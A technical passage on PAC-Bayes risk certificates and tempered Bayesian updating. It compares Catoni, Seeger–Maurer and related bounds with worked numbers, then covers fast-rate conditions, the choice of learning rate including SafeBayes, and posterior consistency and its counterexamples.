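Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate the certificate for two classifiers with equal prior probability. On 500 examples, one makes no mistakes and the other is wrong on half of them. With η = 0.2, ηn is 100 and the integral is (1 + exp(−50))/2, or almost exactly 1/2. At δ = 0.05 the three terms are 0.007, 0.025 and 0.030, so the certificate is 0.062.

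The average training error under the prior in this example is 0.25. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this prior with one that puts all its mass on a single classifier with a training error of 0.1. Any posterior other than the second prior itself would have an infinite divergence from it, so the certificate is 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.155. The first prior gives a better certificate despite its worse average because half of its mass is on a perfect classifier.

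Most of the 0.062 depends little on the two classifiers. The prior accounts for only 0.007, and using the best η, about 0.24, lowers the total only to 0.061. Bounds that use the low training error are much tighter.

### Low training error

Hoeffding's lemma allows for losses that vary as much as the tosses of a fair coin, but the losses of a low-risk classifier vary far less. A classifier with risk R makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − R)^n ≤ exp(−nR), whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives only the bound exp(−2nR²). For R = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the two bounds are about 10⁻⁴³ and 0.14.

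An early theorem by McAllester, from 1998, uses this difference. Let U be the set of classifiers with no training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random draw from the prior restricted to U has an average risk of at most

(ln(1/π(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln n + 1)/n.

McAllester offered theorems of this kind as an alternative to bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Suppose hypotheses with one millionth of the prior mass fit all 10,000 training examples. At δ = 0.05, McAllester's theorem bounds the error by 0.0036, while Catoni's bound is 0.029 even with the best η.

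To cover other training errors as well, we can compare R and r in a different way. As Alquier recounts, Germain, Lacasse and colleagues showed that the proof of Catoni's bound works for any convex function F of the two. With probability at least 1 − δ,

F(ρ[R], ρ[r]) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ/δ) for every ρ,

where ξ is the average of exp(F(R(h), r(h))) over the prior and the sample. It remains to choose F and find a limit for ξ.

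Seeger and Langford chose n kl(r|R), where

kl(p|q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities p and q. For this choice, Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), proved that ξ ≤ 2√n when n ≥ 8. If the losses are 0 or 1, k mistakes have probability C(n, k)R^k(1 − R)^(n−k), and multiplying this by exp(n kl(k/n|R)) cancels every factor that contains R. What remains is

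ξ = Σ C(n, k)(k/n)^k(1 − k/n)^(n−k).

The same sum, about 40.3 for n = 1000, limits how low a learner can keep its regret in coin tossing. Losses strictly between 0 and 1 can only make ξ smaller. The result is the Seeger–Maurer bound:

kl(ρ[r]|ρ[R]) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n for every ρ.

The certificate is the largest value of ρ[R] that satisfies this inequality. When ρ[r] = 0, the left-hand side is −ln(1 − ρ[R]). For the zero-error set with one millionth of the prior mass, the right-hand side is (13.8 + 8.3)/10,000, so the certificate is about 0.0022.

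The earlier version had 2n in place of 2√n and n − 1 in place of n. At n = 10,000, Maurer's version gives the same certificate with a failure probability 100 times smaller. Maurer also showed that ξ is at least √n for losses of 0 or 1, so removing the √n altogether will require a different kind of proof.

Catoni avoids the √n with a function F that contains η. For losses of 0 or 1, ξ is then exactly 1, and

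ρ[R] ≤ [1 − exp(−ηρ[r] − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)]/(1 − exp(−η)).

The Gibbs posterior with the same η minimises this bound too.

Simpler formulas follow from the Seeger–Maurer bound. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p|q) ≥ 2(p − q)², gives a bound like McAllester's of 2003:

ρ[R] ≤ ρ[r] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

For small errors it is better to use kl(p|q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q), which holds when p < q. This leads to a bound by Thiemann and colleagues:

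ρ[R] ≤ [ρ[r] + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/(ηn)]/(1 − η/2) for all ρ and all η between 0 and 2.

The table shows the certificates for three of the examples at δ = 0.05, with the best η for each bound that contains one.

| Bound | Two classifiers, one perfect, n = 500 | Best of 100, training error 0.26, n = 1000 | Zero-error set of mass 10⁻⁶, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catoni, with η/8 | 0.061 | 0.322 | 0.029 |
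| Catoni, 2007 | 0.0074 | 0.316 | 0.0017 |
| From Pinsker's inequality | 0.087 | 0.337 | 0.033 |
| Seeger–Maurer | 0.015 | 0.331 | 0.0022 |
| Thiemann and colleagues | 0.030 | 0.351 | 0.0044 |

The choice of bound makes little difference at a training error of 0.26, but it changes the certificate by a factor of ten or more when the training error is zero. Catoni's 2007 bound is the lowest in every column, but the user must choose a good η before seeing the data. The Seeger–Maurer bound contains no η, and most recent work builds on it, according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several such bounds for language models used in safety oversight and reports that a generalised version of Catoni's bound gave the tightest certificates.

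### What may depend on the data

The learner may choose ρ after seeing the sample but must fix the prior beforehand. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) traces the usual assumptions of a fixed prior, bounded losses and independent examples to one step in the argument, the limit on ξ.

Choosing the prior after seeing the sample can make a certificate false. Suppose a million rules answer 1000 yes-or-no questions by coin flips. The luckiest rule will make about 423 mistakes. A user who then moved all the prior mass to that rule would get a divergence of zero and a certificate of 0.462, although the rule's risk is 0.5. With a uniform prior fixed in advance, the certificate is 0.515.

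One legitimate way to use data in the prior is to split the sample, build the prior from one part and calculate the certificate on the other. In *PAC-Bayes Unleashed*, Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues (2021) build a prior from each half, apply the bound to the opposite half and average the two results, so the posterior can still use every example. In their simulation with ten-dimensional inputs, this gave a tighter certificate than a fixed prior did.

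A prior may even depend on the whole sample if no single example can change it much. Rivasplata and colleagues prove a bound in which the prior is itself a Gibbs posterior. If the learner uses that same distribution to predict, the divergence is zero and the risk exceeds the training error by at most

(2 + 4η√n + ln((1 + √e)/δ))/√n.

For n = 10,000, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.10, however little prior mass the good hypotheses have. But the training error itself may stay high, because at such a high temperature, 100 fewer mistakes raise a hypothesis's weight relative to another's by only a factor of e.

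In both of Catoni's bounds, η must also be fixed in advance. A user who wants to choose among k values can apply the bound to each with failure probability δ/k, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). Alquier describes a grid on which each value of ηn is e times the previous one. For n = 10,000, ten values cover the range from 1 to n, which adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the numerator. The bound of Thiemann and colleagues follows from a bound without η, so it holds for all η at once and a user can tune η freely on the sample.

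For a Gibbs posterior, η affects the predictions as well as the certificate. If the bound is loose, choosing η to minimise it may therefore give a posterior that predicts poorly, as Alquier also notes.

### From certificate to oracle bound

A certificate of 0.12 does not show whether the class contains a much better hypothesis, or how fast the error would fall with more data. An oracle bound, which compares the learner's risk with the lowest risk in the class, does show how fast the error would fall. The learner cannot calculate this bound, however, because it involves unknown risks.

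To derive one, we go back to the proof of Catoni's bound and use Jensen's inequality in place of Markov's. This removes the δ term and gives a bound on the expected risk:

E[ρ_η[R]] ≤ E[min over ρ of {ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn)}] + η/8.

The minimum is at most the value for any fixed ρ, and for a fixed ρ the expected value of ρ[r] is ρ[R]. With the prior restricted to A_ε, the hypotheses whose risk is within ε of the lowest, this becomes

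expected excess risk ≤ ε + η/8 + ln(1/π(A_ε))/(ηn).

If the prior mass is at least (ε/c)^d, setting ε = 1/n and choosing the best η gives

expected excess risk ≤ 1/n + √(d ln(cn)/(2n)),

which is of order √(d ln n/n). This is the earlier regret bound for bounded convex losses divided by n, although here the loss need not be convex. With d = 10, c = 1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.068. Rates closer to 1/n require further conditions on the losses.

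A version that holds with high probability also has to rule out samples on which the good hypotheses do unusually badly. Alquier applies Catoni's bound in both directions, which shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ_η[R] ≤ ρ[R] + η/4 + 2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/(ηn) for every ρ.

In the example, the excess risk is then at most about 0.14 at δ = 0.05. The bound is tighter for a restricted prior because A_ε does not depend on the sample, so we need only apply Hoeffding's inequality once, to the average loss under that prior. This adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) ≈ 0.014 instead of doubling the other terms, and the total is about 0.083.

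### A single draw or an average

The certificates so far limit the average risk under ρ, but a user may want to draw one hypothesis and keep it. Alquier proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + η/8 + (ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(ηn),

where a density replaces the ratio if the prior is continuous. For the Gibbs posterior, ln(ρ_η(h)/π(h)) equals −ηn r(h) − ln Z, so the training error cancels. The certificate is then the same for every h that the user might draw, and it equals the minimum of Catoni's bound. In the example with two classifiers it is again 0.062, but the failure probability of 5% now has to cover unlucky draws as well as unlucky samples.

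The certificate for the average risk also covers the averaged predictor if the loss is convex. For a weighted majority vote, the certificate doubles, to 0.124 in the example, which is very pessimistic because the vote always follows the perfect classifier. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reports that other researchers have derived bounds for the vote that use both the mean and the variance of a randomly drawn classifier's error.

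Lemire Paquin and colleagues study the single predictor whose parameters are the mean of ρ. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the certificate for the random draw also covers this predictor. For other losses, they take the loss at the mean minus the average loss under ρ and examine how much this difference can change between the training sample and new data. This change adds a term to the certificate, which shrinks like 1/√n for smooth losses and models. The term is smaller when the model's outputs respond less to changes in the parameters near the mean.

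### Unbounded losses

Squared and logarithmic losses can be arbitrarily large. The proof of Catoni's bound requires bounded losses only for Hoeffding's lemma, so another bound on the exponential moment can replace the lemma. A loss ℓ is sub-Gaussian if E[exp(t(ℓ − E[ℓ]))] ≤ exp(Ct²) for some constant C and every t. If this holds for every hypothesis with the same C, the term η/8 becomes Cη. For a normally distributed loss with variance σ², C is σ²/2. Wang and Yang also allow sub-exponential losses, which can take large values somewhat more often.

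Haddouche and colleagues let the limit K(h) on the loss vary between hypotheses. In linear regression, for example, a predictor with large coefficients can make larger errors. Their bound replaces η/8 with

(1/(ηn)) ln π[exp(nη²K²/2)],

so the prior must give very little mass to hypotheses with a large K. A Gaussian prior meets this requirement if K grows in proportion to the coefficients and η is at most of order 1/√n. If K grows with their square, as it does for squared loss, the average is infinite.

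Heavy-tailed losses, such as insurance claims with occasional catastrophes, may have no finite exponential moment at all. If V is the average variance of the loss under the prior, a bound by Alquier and Guedj, which Holland quotes, limits the gap between ρ[R] and ρ[r] to

√(V ∫ (dρ/dπ)² dπ/(nδ)).

The bound contains 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ), and for a prior restricted to a set A, the integral is 1/π(A) instead of ln(1/π(A)). With V = 1/4, n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and π(A) equal to one in a million, the bound is about 22, compared with 0.029 from Catoni's bound for losses between 0 and 1.

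Holland recovers the logarithms by changing the estimate of the risk. In place of the training error, the learner uses

(s/n) Σ ψ(ℓ_i(h)/s),

where ψ(u) = u − u³/6 for u up to √2 and stays constant beyond that. No single loss can then count for more than about 0.94s, however large it is. The guarantee requires three finite moments and a known upper limit on the second. It contains KL(ρ‖π)/√n and ln(1/δ)/√n, along with terms for the second moment and the quality of the prior, and a Gibbs posterior with the truncated estimate in its exponent minimises it. In the same example, the divergence term is 13.8/100 ≈ 0.14.

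## When does error fall like 1/n, and how high must the temperature be?

For a class with d parameters, the oracle bound for the Gibbs posterior is of order √(d ln n/n). Audibert's lower bound shows that any learner who draws one hypothesis from the class does little better than this on at least one source of data. But many sources are more favourable. If hypotheses that predict almost equally well also have almost the same losses on individual examples, the error of a random draw falls like d/n, at a temperature that stays constant as the sample grows.

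### The Bernstein condition

Let h* be the best hypothesis in the class, and let Δ(h) = R(h) − R(h*) be the excess risk of h. A learner can tell h from h* only by the difference between their training errors. This difference has mean Δ(h) and standard deviation √(V(h)/n), where V(h) is the variance of ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*), the excess loss on one example. If V(h) is about 1 for every h, hypotheses with an excess risk of up to about 1/√n can match h* on the training set. If V(h) is at most KΔ(h), the standard deviation is at most √(KΔ(h)/n), and the mean exceeds this bound once Δ(h) is greater than K/n.

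The Bernstein condition requires this kind of link between variance and mean. It holds with constant K if

E[(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*))²] ≤ K Δ(h) for every h.

Alquier lists several cases. In classification without noise, h* makes no mistakes, so the squared excess loss is 1 when h errs and 0 otherwise. Its mean is R(h) = Δ(h), so K = 1. Suppose instead that noise flips 10% of the labels and h* is the noiseless rule. The two losses differ only where h and h* disagree. On such an input, h* is right with probability 0.9 and h with probability 0.1, so the average excess loss is 0.8 and its average square is 1. This gives K = 1/0.8 = 1.25. With 49% noise, K rises to 50.

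Squared loss satisfies the condition on a convex class, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. Let predictions and answers lie in [0, 1], and let D be the mean squared difference between the predictions of h and h*. Squared loss changes at most twice as fast as the prediction, so the left-hand side of the condition is at most 4D. The risk of the midpoint of h and h* is D/4 below the average of their risks. The midpoint belongs to the class, so its risk is at least R(h*). Hence D/4 ≤ Δ(h)/2, and the condition holds with K = 8. Using a point close to h* instead of the midpoint improves this to K = 4.

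Lecué and Mendelson argued against low temperatures using a pair of hypotheses that does not form a convex class and violates the condition. The two hypotheses always disagree, so the squared excess loss is always 1, while the excess risk is only 2/√n. To satisfy the condition, K would have to be at least √n/2, which is 500 for a million examples.

### A bound of order 1/n

To use the condition, Alquier repeats the proof of the slow oracle bound with two changes. The proof compares each hypothesis with h*, and Bernstein's inequality replaces Hoeffding's lemma. Write Δ_n(h) = r(h) − r(h*) for the difference in training error. For losses between 0 and C,

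E[exp(ηn(Δ(h) − Δ_n(h)))] ≤ exp(g(ηC) η²nKΔ(h)), where g(x) = (eˣ − 1 − x)/x².

Hoeffding's lemma would give the exponent η²nC²/8 for a single loss, whether h is good or bad. The new exponent shrinks with the excess risk. If η = 1/max(2K, C), then g(ηC) is below 1 and the exponent is at most ηnΔ(h)/2. Moving it to the left-hand side gives

E[exp(ηn(Δ(h)/2 − Δ_n(h)))] ≤ 1.

The remaining steps are the same as for the slow bound. With T = 1/η = max(2K, C), the result for every fixed distribution ρ is

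E[ρ_η[Δ]] ≤ 2ρ[Δ] + 2T KL(ρ‖π)/n.

If ρ is the prior restricted to A_ε, the right-hand side is at most 2ε + 2T ln(1/π(A_ε))/n. The slow bound also contained a term proportional to η, which required the temperature to grow roughly like √n. This bound has no such term, so a constant temperature is enough.

When the prior mass is at least (ε/c)^d, the best tolerance is ε = dT/n, and

expected excess risk ≤ (2dT/n)(1 + ln(cn/(dT))).

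This is of order d ln n/n. For d = 20 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.018, and its square root, the slow rate, is about 0.136. The constants narrow this gap considerably. With c = 1 and noiseless classification, where T = 2, the fast-rate bound is 0.052 and the slow-rate bound is 0.096. With a million examples, they are 0.0009 and 0.012.

Some problems have rates between 1/√n and 1/n. Suppose the input is a number and the probability of a yes rises steadily through 1/2 as the input increases. Each hypothesis answers yes above some threshold. A threshold at a small distance s from the best one disagrees with it on a share of the inputs proportional to s. Labels there are almost equally likely to be yes or no, so the excess risk Δ is only of order s², and the mean squared excess loss is of order s, or √Δ. More generally, if the mean squared excess loss is at most KΔ^β for some β between 0 and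 1, setting Δ equal to √(KΔ^β/n) suggests a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)). Alquier reports that this rate has been proved and that no method can improve on it in general. In the threshold problem β = 1/2, so the error falls like n^(−2/3), up to logarithms, and the temperature has to grow like n^(1/3).

### Removing the logarithm

The factor ln n comes from the divergence between the prior and a shrinking neighbourhood of h*. Catoni removed it by measuring the divergence from a localised prior π* instead. This prior has weights proportional to π(h) exp(−ηnΔ(h)/4), so it is already concentrated on good hypotheses. π* cannot be computed because it depends on unknown risks, but it appears only in the proof, and the learner still uses the Gibbs posterior with the original prior. The proof can use π* because the last exponential inequality holds for each h separately, so we can average it over any distribution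 that does not depend on the sample.

The two divergences are related by

KL(ρ‖π*) = KL(ρ‖π) + (ηn/4)ρ[Δ] + ln ∫ exp(−ηnΔ/4) dπ.

For the Gibbs posterior, the middle term cancels half of the excess risk on the left-hand side of the proof. The other half remains, and the bound becomes

E[ρ_η[Δ]] ≤ 3ρ[Δ] + 4T KL(ρ‖π*)/n for every fixed ρ.

Choosing ρ = π* makes the divergence zero, so the expected excess risk is at most three times the average excess risk under π*. If the prior mass within ε of the best hypothesis is proportional to ε^d, the average of Δ under weights π(h) exp(−bΔ(h)) is at most d/b. Here b = n/(4T), so the bound is 12dT/n, with no logarithmic factor. Catoni used this calculation to define dimension as the largest value, over all b > 0, of b times that average.

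The larger constant offsets much of the gain when n is small. For d = 20 and T = 2, the localised bound is 0.048 at n = 10,000, compared with 0.052 for the earlier bound. At n = 1,000,000, the two bounds are 0.0005 and 0.0009.

Localisation helps finite classes too. With equal prior probabilities and all of ρ on h*, the bound is 4T/n times the logarithm of Σ exp(−nΔ(h)/(4T)). Hypotheses clearly worse than h* add almost nothing to this sum. Suppose one of 100 classifiers is perfect and the other 99 each have a risk of 0.05. With 1000 examples, the localised bound is 0.0014, while the unlocalised bound, which uses ln 100, is 0.018.

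### The largest safe learning rate

Bernstein's inequality needs bounded losses, which excludes most uses of logarithmic loss. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, start instead from the central condition, which van Erven and colleagues had introduced. It holds at η̄ > 0 if

E[exp(−η̄(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*)))] ≤ 1 for every h.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that h has a loss more than a below that of h* on one example is then at most exp(−η̄a). For losses in [0, C], the Bernstein condition implies the central condition with η̄ = 1/max(K, C).

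If no excess loss is greater than u, Grünwald and Mehta's theorem gives, for every η below η̄ and every fixed ρ,

E[ρ_η[Δ]] ≤ (1 + ηu)/(1 − η/η̄) × (ρ[Δ] + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn)).

The first factor grows without bound as η approaches η̄, so the theorem's guarantee holds only for learning rates below η̄. At η = η̄/2, the factor is 2 + η̄u.

Under logarithmic loss, a correct probability model satisfies the condition at η̄ = 1. In this case, exp(−(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*))) is the ratio of the density of h to that of h*, and its expected value is 1 because h* is the true distribution. The condition also holds at η̄ = 1 for a wrong model that is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its distributions.

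For other wrong models, the safe rate can be lower. Consider data from a normal distribution with variance σ², and a model of normal distributions with unknown mean and an assumed variance s². If m is the distance between a hypothesis's mean and the true one, the expected value in the central condition is

exp(−ηm²/(2s²) + η²m²σ²/(2s⁴)).

This is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ s²/σ². If the statistician assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, the largest safe η is 1/4. With that η and a very wide prior, the Gibbs posterior for the mean has variance s²/(ηn) = 4/n, which is the sampling variance of the average. Bayes' rule gives a variance of 1/n, which overstates the precision by a factor of four. If the data vary less than the model assumes, η̄ is above 1 and Bayes' rule updates too slowly.

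In that example a learning rate above η̄ makes the posterior overconfident but leaves its centre in place. It can also favour the wrong hypothesis, as in an example by Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Their model contains only two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the real coin has probability 0.6, so that the second hypothesis is the better one. The central condition requires

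0.6 × 4^(−η) + 0.4 × 4^η ≤ 1,

which holds up to η̄ = ln 1.5/ln 4 ≈ 0.29. Under Bayes' rule, each toss changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of 4. At η = 0.29 the factor is 1.5, the same as in a comparison of coins with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. In about 6% of samples of 50 tosses, tails outnumber heads. If they do so by 26 to 24, Bayes' rule gives odds of 16 to 1 for the worse hypothesis, and the safe learning rate gives 2.25 to 1. Adding all the probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 to the model would make it correct and raise η̄ to 1.

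For unbounded losses, a bound on excess risk needs one further assumption, which Grünwald and Mehta call the witness condition. If a hypothesis is worse than h* on average, at least a fixed share of that excess must come from losses below some limit. Suppose h* always has a loss of 1, while a competitor has a loss of 0 except on one example in a million, where its loss is two million. The competitor's risk is 2, twice that of h*. Yet in 99.9% of samples of 1000 examples it has no loss, and no learning rule could tell from those samples that it is worse. The witness condition rules out such cases but still allows some heavy-tailed losses.

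### Regression with the wrong noise

Grünwald and van Ommen tested ordinary Bayesian updating on a mildly wrong model. The model predicts a number Y as a linear function of up to 50 inputs plus normal noise, whose variance is unknown but the same for every observation. The coefficients, the variance and the number of inputs have standard priors. A fair coin flip determines the type of each observation. In one type, Y and all the inputs are zero. In the other, the inputs are random and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/20.

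The model contains the true regression function, and the prior gives reasonable probability to the version with four variables. The model's only error is to assume constant noise, but ordinary Bayesian updating still overfitted badly, putting most of its weight on versions with far too many variables. Up to about 100 observations, its average squared prediction error was about three times the best possible, and the posterior also understated that error. With 100 candidate variables instead of 50, it needed many more observations to recover. When the noise was constant, ordinary updating performed very well, and extra variables did no harm.

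A smaller learning rate fixed most of the problem. The method then needed about twice as many observations as in the experiment with constant noise, which is reasonable when half of them contain almost no information. In a related experiment with polynomials of degree up to 50, η ≈ 0.4 was enough at 100 observations.

The failure is consistent with the regret bound for logarithmic loss, even though the hypothesis with the lowest logarithmic risk here also has the lowest squared error, because a Bayesian mixture need not resemble any single member of the model. With the two coins, an equal mixture predicts heads with probability 1/2. If the real coin is fair, the mixture has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.69, whereas each hypothesis has 0.92.

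Similarly, in the regression, all the fitted functions pass close to zero at the observations with zero inputs and scatter elsewhere. A mixture of such functions, each with a low noise variance, can imitate noise that varies with the inputs, which no single member of the model can do. This lowers the logarithmic loss. But squared error depends only on the mean of the mixture, and the average of many overfitted functions is still a poor estimate of the true function.

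Grünwald and van Ommen chose these data to expose the problem, and they leave open how often it occurs in practice. The problem weakened but persisted when the easy observations were only close to zero. One alternative prior avoided the problem until they raised the share of easy observations. Common methods for choosing the number of variables, including cross-validation, also had serious trouble.

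### Choosing η from the data

The largest safe learning rate η depends on the unknown source of the data. A Bayesian might estimate η by maximising the probability that the averaged distribution gives to the data. In these experiments, that method chose values near 1 and did not help, because it favours the mixtures that cause the problem.

Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm uses a different score. For each η on a grid from 1 down to 2^(−8), it computes the tempered posterior from the observations so far, then records the average logarithmic loss on the next observation of a hypothesis drawn from that posterior. It chooses the η with the lowest total. Disagreement between the hypotheses no longer improves the score. With the two coins, a random draw has an expected loss of 0.92 whatever the weights, so mixing them gains nothing. When the posterior is concentrated, the two scores are nearly equal,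 and SafeBayes chooses η much as the ordinary Bayesian method does.

A second version scores the single distribution whose parameters are the posterior means. Both versions predicted well when the model was wrong, and were only slightly worse than Bayes' rule when it was correct. In one experiment with a correct model and all 50 variables fixed in advance, they did better than Bayes' rule. Typical coefficients under the prior in that experiment were much larger than the true ones, and a lower η compensated for this mismatch.

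The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete than the experiments. Grünwald proved that SafeBayes converges to the best distribution in the model when the prior puts enough mass near that distribution, but the proof requires bounded density ratios. The result also applies to the average of the posteriors from all rounds, as in the progressive mixture, and not to the last posterior alone.

A user can also avoid estimating η. Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, prove convergence for Gibbs posteriors whose learning rate is a small enough constant. How small it must be depends on the source, so they suggest letting η fall slowly as n grows. It eventually drops below the unknown limit, with a negligible effect on the rate. Their harder examples require η to fall faster.

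### How much can Bayesian classification overfit?

The regression experiments do not show how bad the error can become. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, answer this question exactly for a closely related rule, which chooses the distribution ρ that minimises

n H(ρ[r]) + λ KL(ρ‖π), subject to ρ[r] ≤ 1/2.

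Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable, and both terms are in bits. The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to list the mistakes on the training sample. If the average training error under the prior is below 1/2, the solution is a Gibbs posterior with learning rate

η = (1/λ) ln((1 − ρ[r])/ρ[r]).

At λ = 1 it is also a Bayesian posterior, under a model in which noise flips every label with the same unknown probability. The learner estimates that probability by maximising the marginal likelihood. With a training error of 10%, η is ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

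Suppose that some distribution ρ* has risk R* and a divergence from the prior of at most 10 bits, however large the sample. One might expect the learner to approach R* as n grows. Zhu and colleagues prove that at λ = 1 the worst-case limit of the expected error is instead

1 − 2^(−H(R*)).

If a risk of 0.10 is attainable, this limit is about 0.28.

The construction contains one good rule, with risk R* and at least a fixed prior probability, and an endless list of bad rules, each with risk R′. The prior probability of the i-th bad rule falls only a little faster than 1/i. Each bad rule has probability (1 − R′)ⁿ of making no mistakes on n examples, so the learner finds one with no mistakes among roughly the first (1 − R′)^(−n). Putting all the weight on that rule adds about n log₂(1/(1 − R′)) bits of divergence and no bits for mistakes. The good rule needs nH(R*) bits for its mistakes and only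 a few for the divergence. The bad rule therefore has the lower total if log₂(1/(1 − R′)) is below H(R*). For R* = 0.10 and R′ = 0.27, the totals per example are 0.45 bits for the bad rule and 0.47 for the good one.

The model is wrong because the inputs used by the bad rules also carry information about the label, so the good rule's mistakes are not independent of the inputs. The good rule has a fixed prior probability, so a lack of prior mass does not cause the overfitting. A larger λ counters the overfitting by giving the divergence more weight. The table gives the worst-case limits from Zhu and colleagues' formula when a risk of 0.10 is attainable.

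| λ | Worst-case limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

No constant λ brings the limit down to 0.10. This doesn't contradict the Bernstein condition, which allows a constant temperature. In the construction with R′ = 0.27, every bad rule is worse by 0.17, so K is at most 1/0.17 ≈ 5.9, and an ordinary Gibbs posterior at a temperature of about 12 would converge to the good rule. But an opponent who knows the temperature can raise K by choosing bad rules whose error is closer to the good rule's.

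To be safe against every source, λ has to grow with n. Zhu and colleagues bound the excess over R*, for R* below 1/2, by a constant times

1/λ + λ(KL(ρ*‖π) + log₂ n)/n + √((log₂ n)³/n),

where the constant increases as R* approaches 1/2. The bound tends to zero if λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. The best choice is λ = √(n/(KL(ρ*‖π) + log₂ n)), which is about 21 for 10,000 examples and a divergence of 10 bits. The error then approaches R* at a rate of 1/√n, up to logarithms. If λ grows faster than n, the data have too little influence and the learner can stay close to the prior.

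In Bayesian terms, a λ other than 1 corresponds to a prior on the noise level that changes with the sample size. Any fixed prior on the noise level leads to the same limit as λ = 1, so a Bayesian cannot avoid the problem by choosing a better fixed prior.

A full Bayesian analysis would integrate over the noise level instead of estimating it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the lower bounds also hold for the resulting posterior. With a fixed prior on the noise level, the posterior's worst-case limiting error is at least 1 − 2^(−H(R*)), or 0.28 in the example. They have no matching upper bound, so the error might be higher than this. They also leave open whether the posterior would converge to R* under a prior on the noise level that corresponds to a growing λ.

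## Where does the prior-mass condition come from in Bayesian statistics?

Ordinary Bayesian updating is exponential weighting with logarithmic loss and η = 1. Statisticians often assume that all the observations come from one fixed distribution. They then judge the updating by whether, and how fast, the posterior concentrates around that distribution as n grows, rather than by its regret. Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, calls this the frequentist analysis of posterior distributions.

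Let h* be the true distribution, with density p*, and suppose the class contains it. Under logarithmic loss, the excess risk Δ(h) is the KL divergence of p* from p_h, which is the average of ln(p*/p_h) over new observations. Most theorems measure closeness by the Hellinger distance H, where H² = ∫(√p_h − √p*)². This distance is at most √2, and its square never exceeds Δ(h). But a small Hellinger distance does not guarantee a small excess risk, because Δ(h) is infinite whenever an event has probability zero under h but positive probability under h*.

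The posterior is consistent if its mass outside every Hellinger ball around h* tends to zero. It has contraction rate ε_n if this remains true for balls whose radius shrinks in proportion to ε_n. In this section ε is a distance, so ε² replaces the tolerance ε in the earlier bounds.

### Schwartz's theorem

Doob proved in 1949 that, for almost any prior, the set of true distributions at which the posterior is inconsistent has prior probability zero. This guarantee is limited, because a prior that puts all its mass on a fair coin satisfies the theorem even though its posterior is inconsistent for every other coin.

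In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz gave conditions for posterior consistency at a particular h*. The prior must give positive mass to the set {h: Δ(h) < δ} for every δ > 0, and there must be tests that distinguish h* from the hypotheses outside a neighbourhood of h*. In *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, Kleijn and Zhao (2017) state a version that replaces explicit tests with the requirement that finitely many Hellinger balls of any given radius cover the class.

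Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with excess risk δ loses weight relative to h* by a factor of about exp(−nδ). If the hypotheses with excess risk below δ have prior mass m > 0, their total weight is therefore at least roughly m exp(−nδ). The tests limit the total weight of the distant hypotheses to about exp(−cn) for some c > 0. If δ is less than c, the hypotheses with excess risk below δ outweigh the distant ones for all large n, however small m is.

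### How a posterior can go wrong

David Freedman showed in 1963 that a posterior can converge to the wrong distribution even if the prior assigns mass to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth. In his example, the observations are positive integers from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

A simple prior produces the same failure. It puts half of its mass on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 and spreads the other half over copies of the true distribution truncated at an integer K, with probabilities proportional to exp(−e^K). For large K such a copy is very close to the truth in Hellinger distance, so every Hellinger ball around h* has positive mass. But each copy gives zero probability to all integers above K, so its excess risk is infinite. Among 1000 observations, at least one almost certainly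 exceeds 15, which eliminates every copy with K up to 15. The remaining copies have a prior mass below exp(−8,000,000). The likelihood of the wrong geometric distribution falls behind that of the truth by a factor of only about 9 per observation, or 10^954 in total, so it gets nearly all the weight. Schwartz's first condition excludes this prior.

Persi Diaconis and Freedman published a more troubling case in 1986. A statistician wants to estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, and uses a standard type of prior for the shape. For some true shapes, the posterior for the centre does not converge to the correct value. Kleijn and Zhao write that Freedman's counterexamples greatly discredited Bayesian methods for problems with infinitely many parameters. They consider this damage to the methods' reputation hard to justify given Schwartz's theorem.

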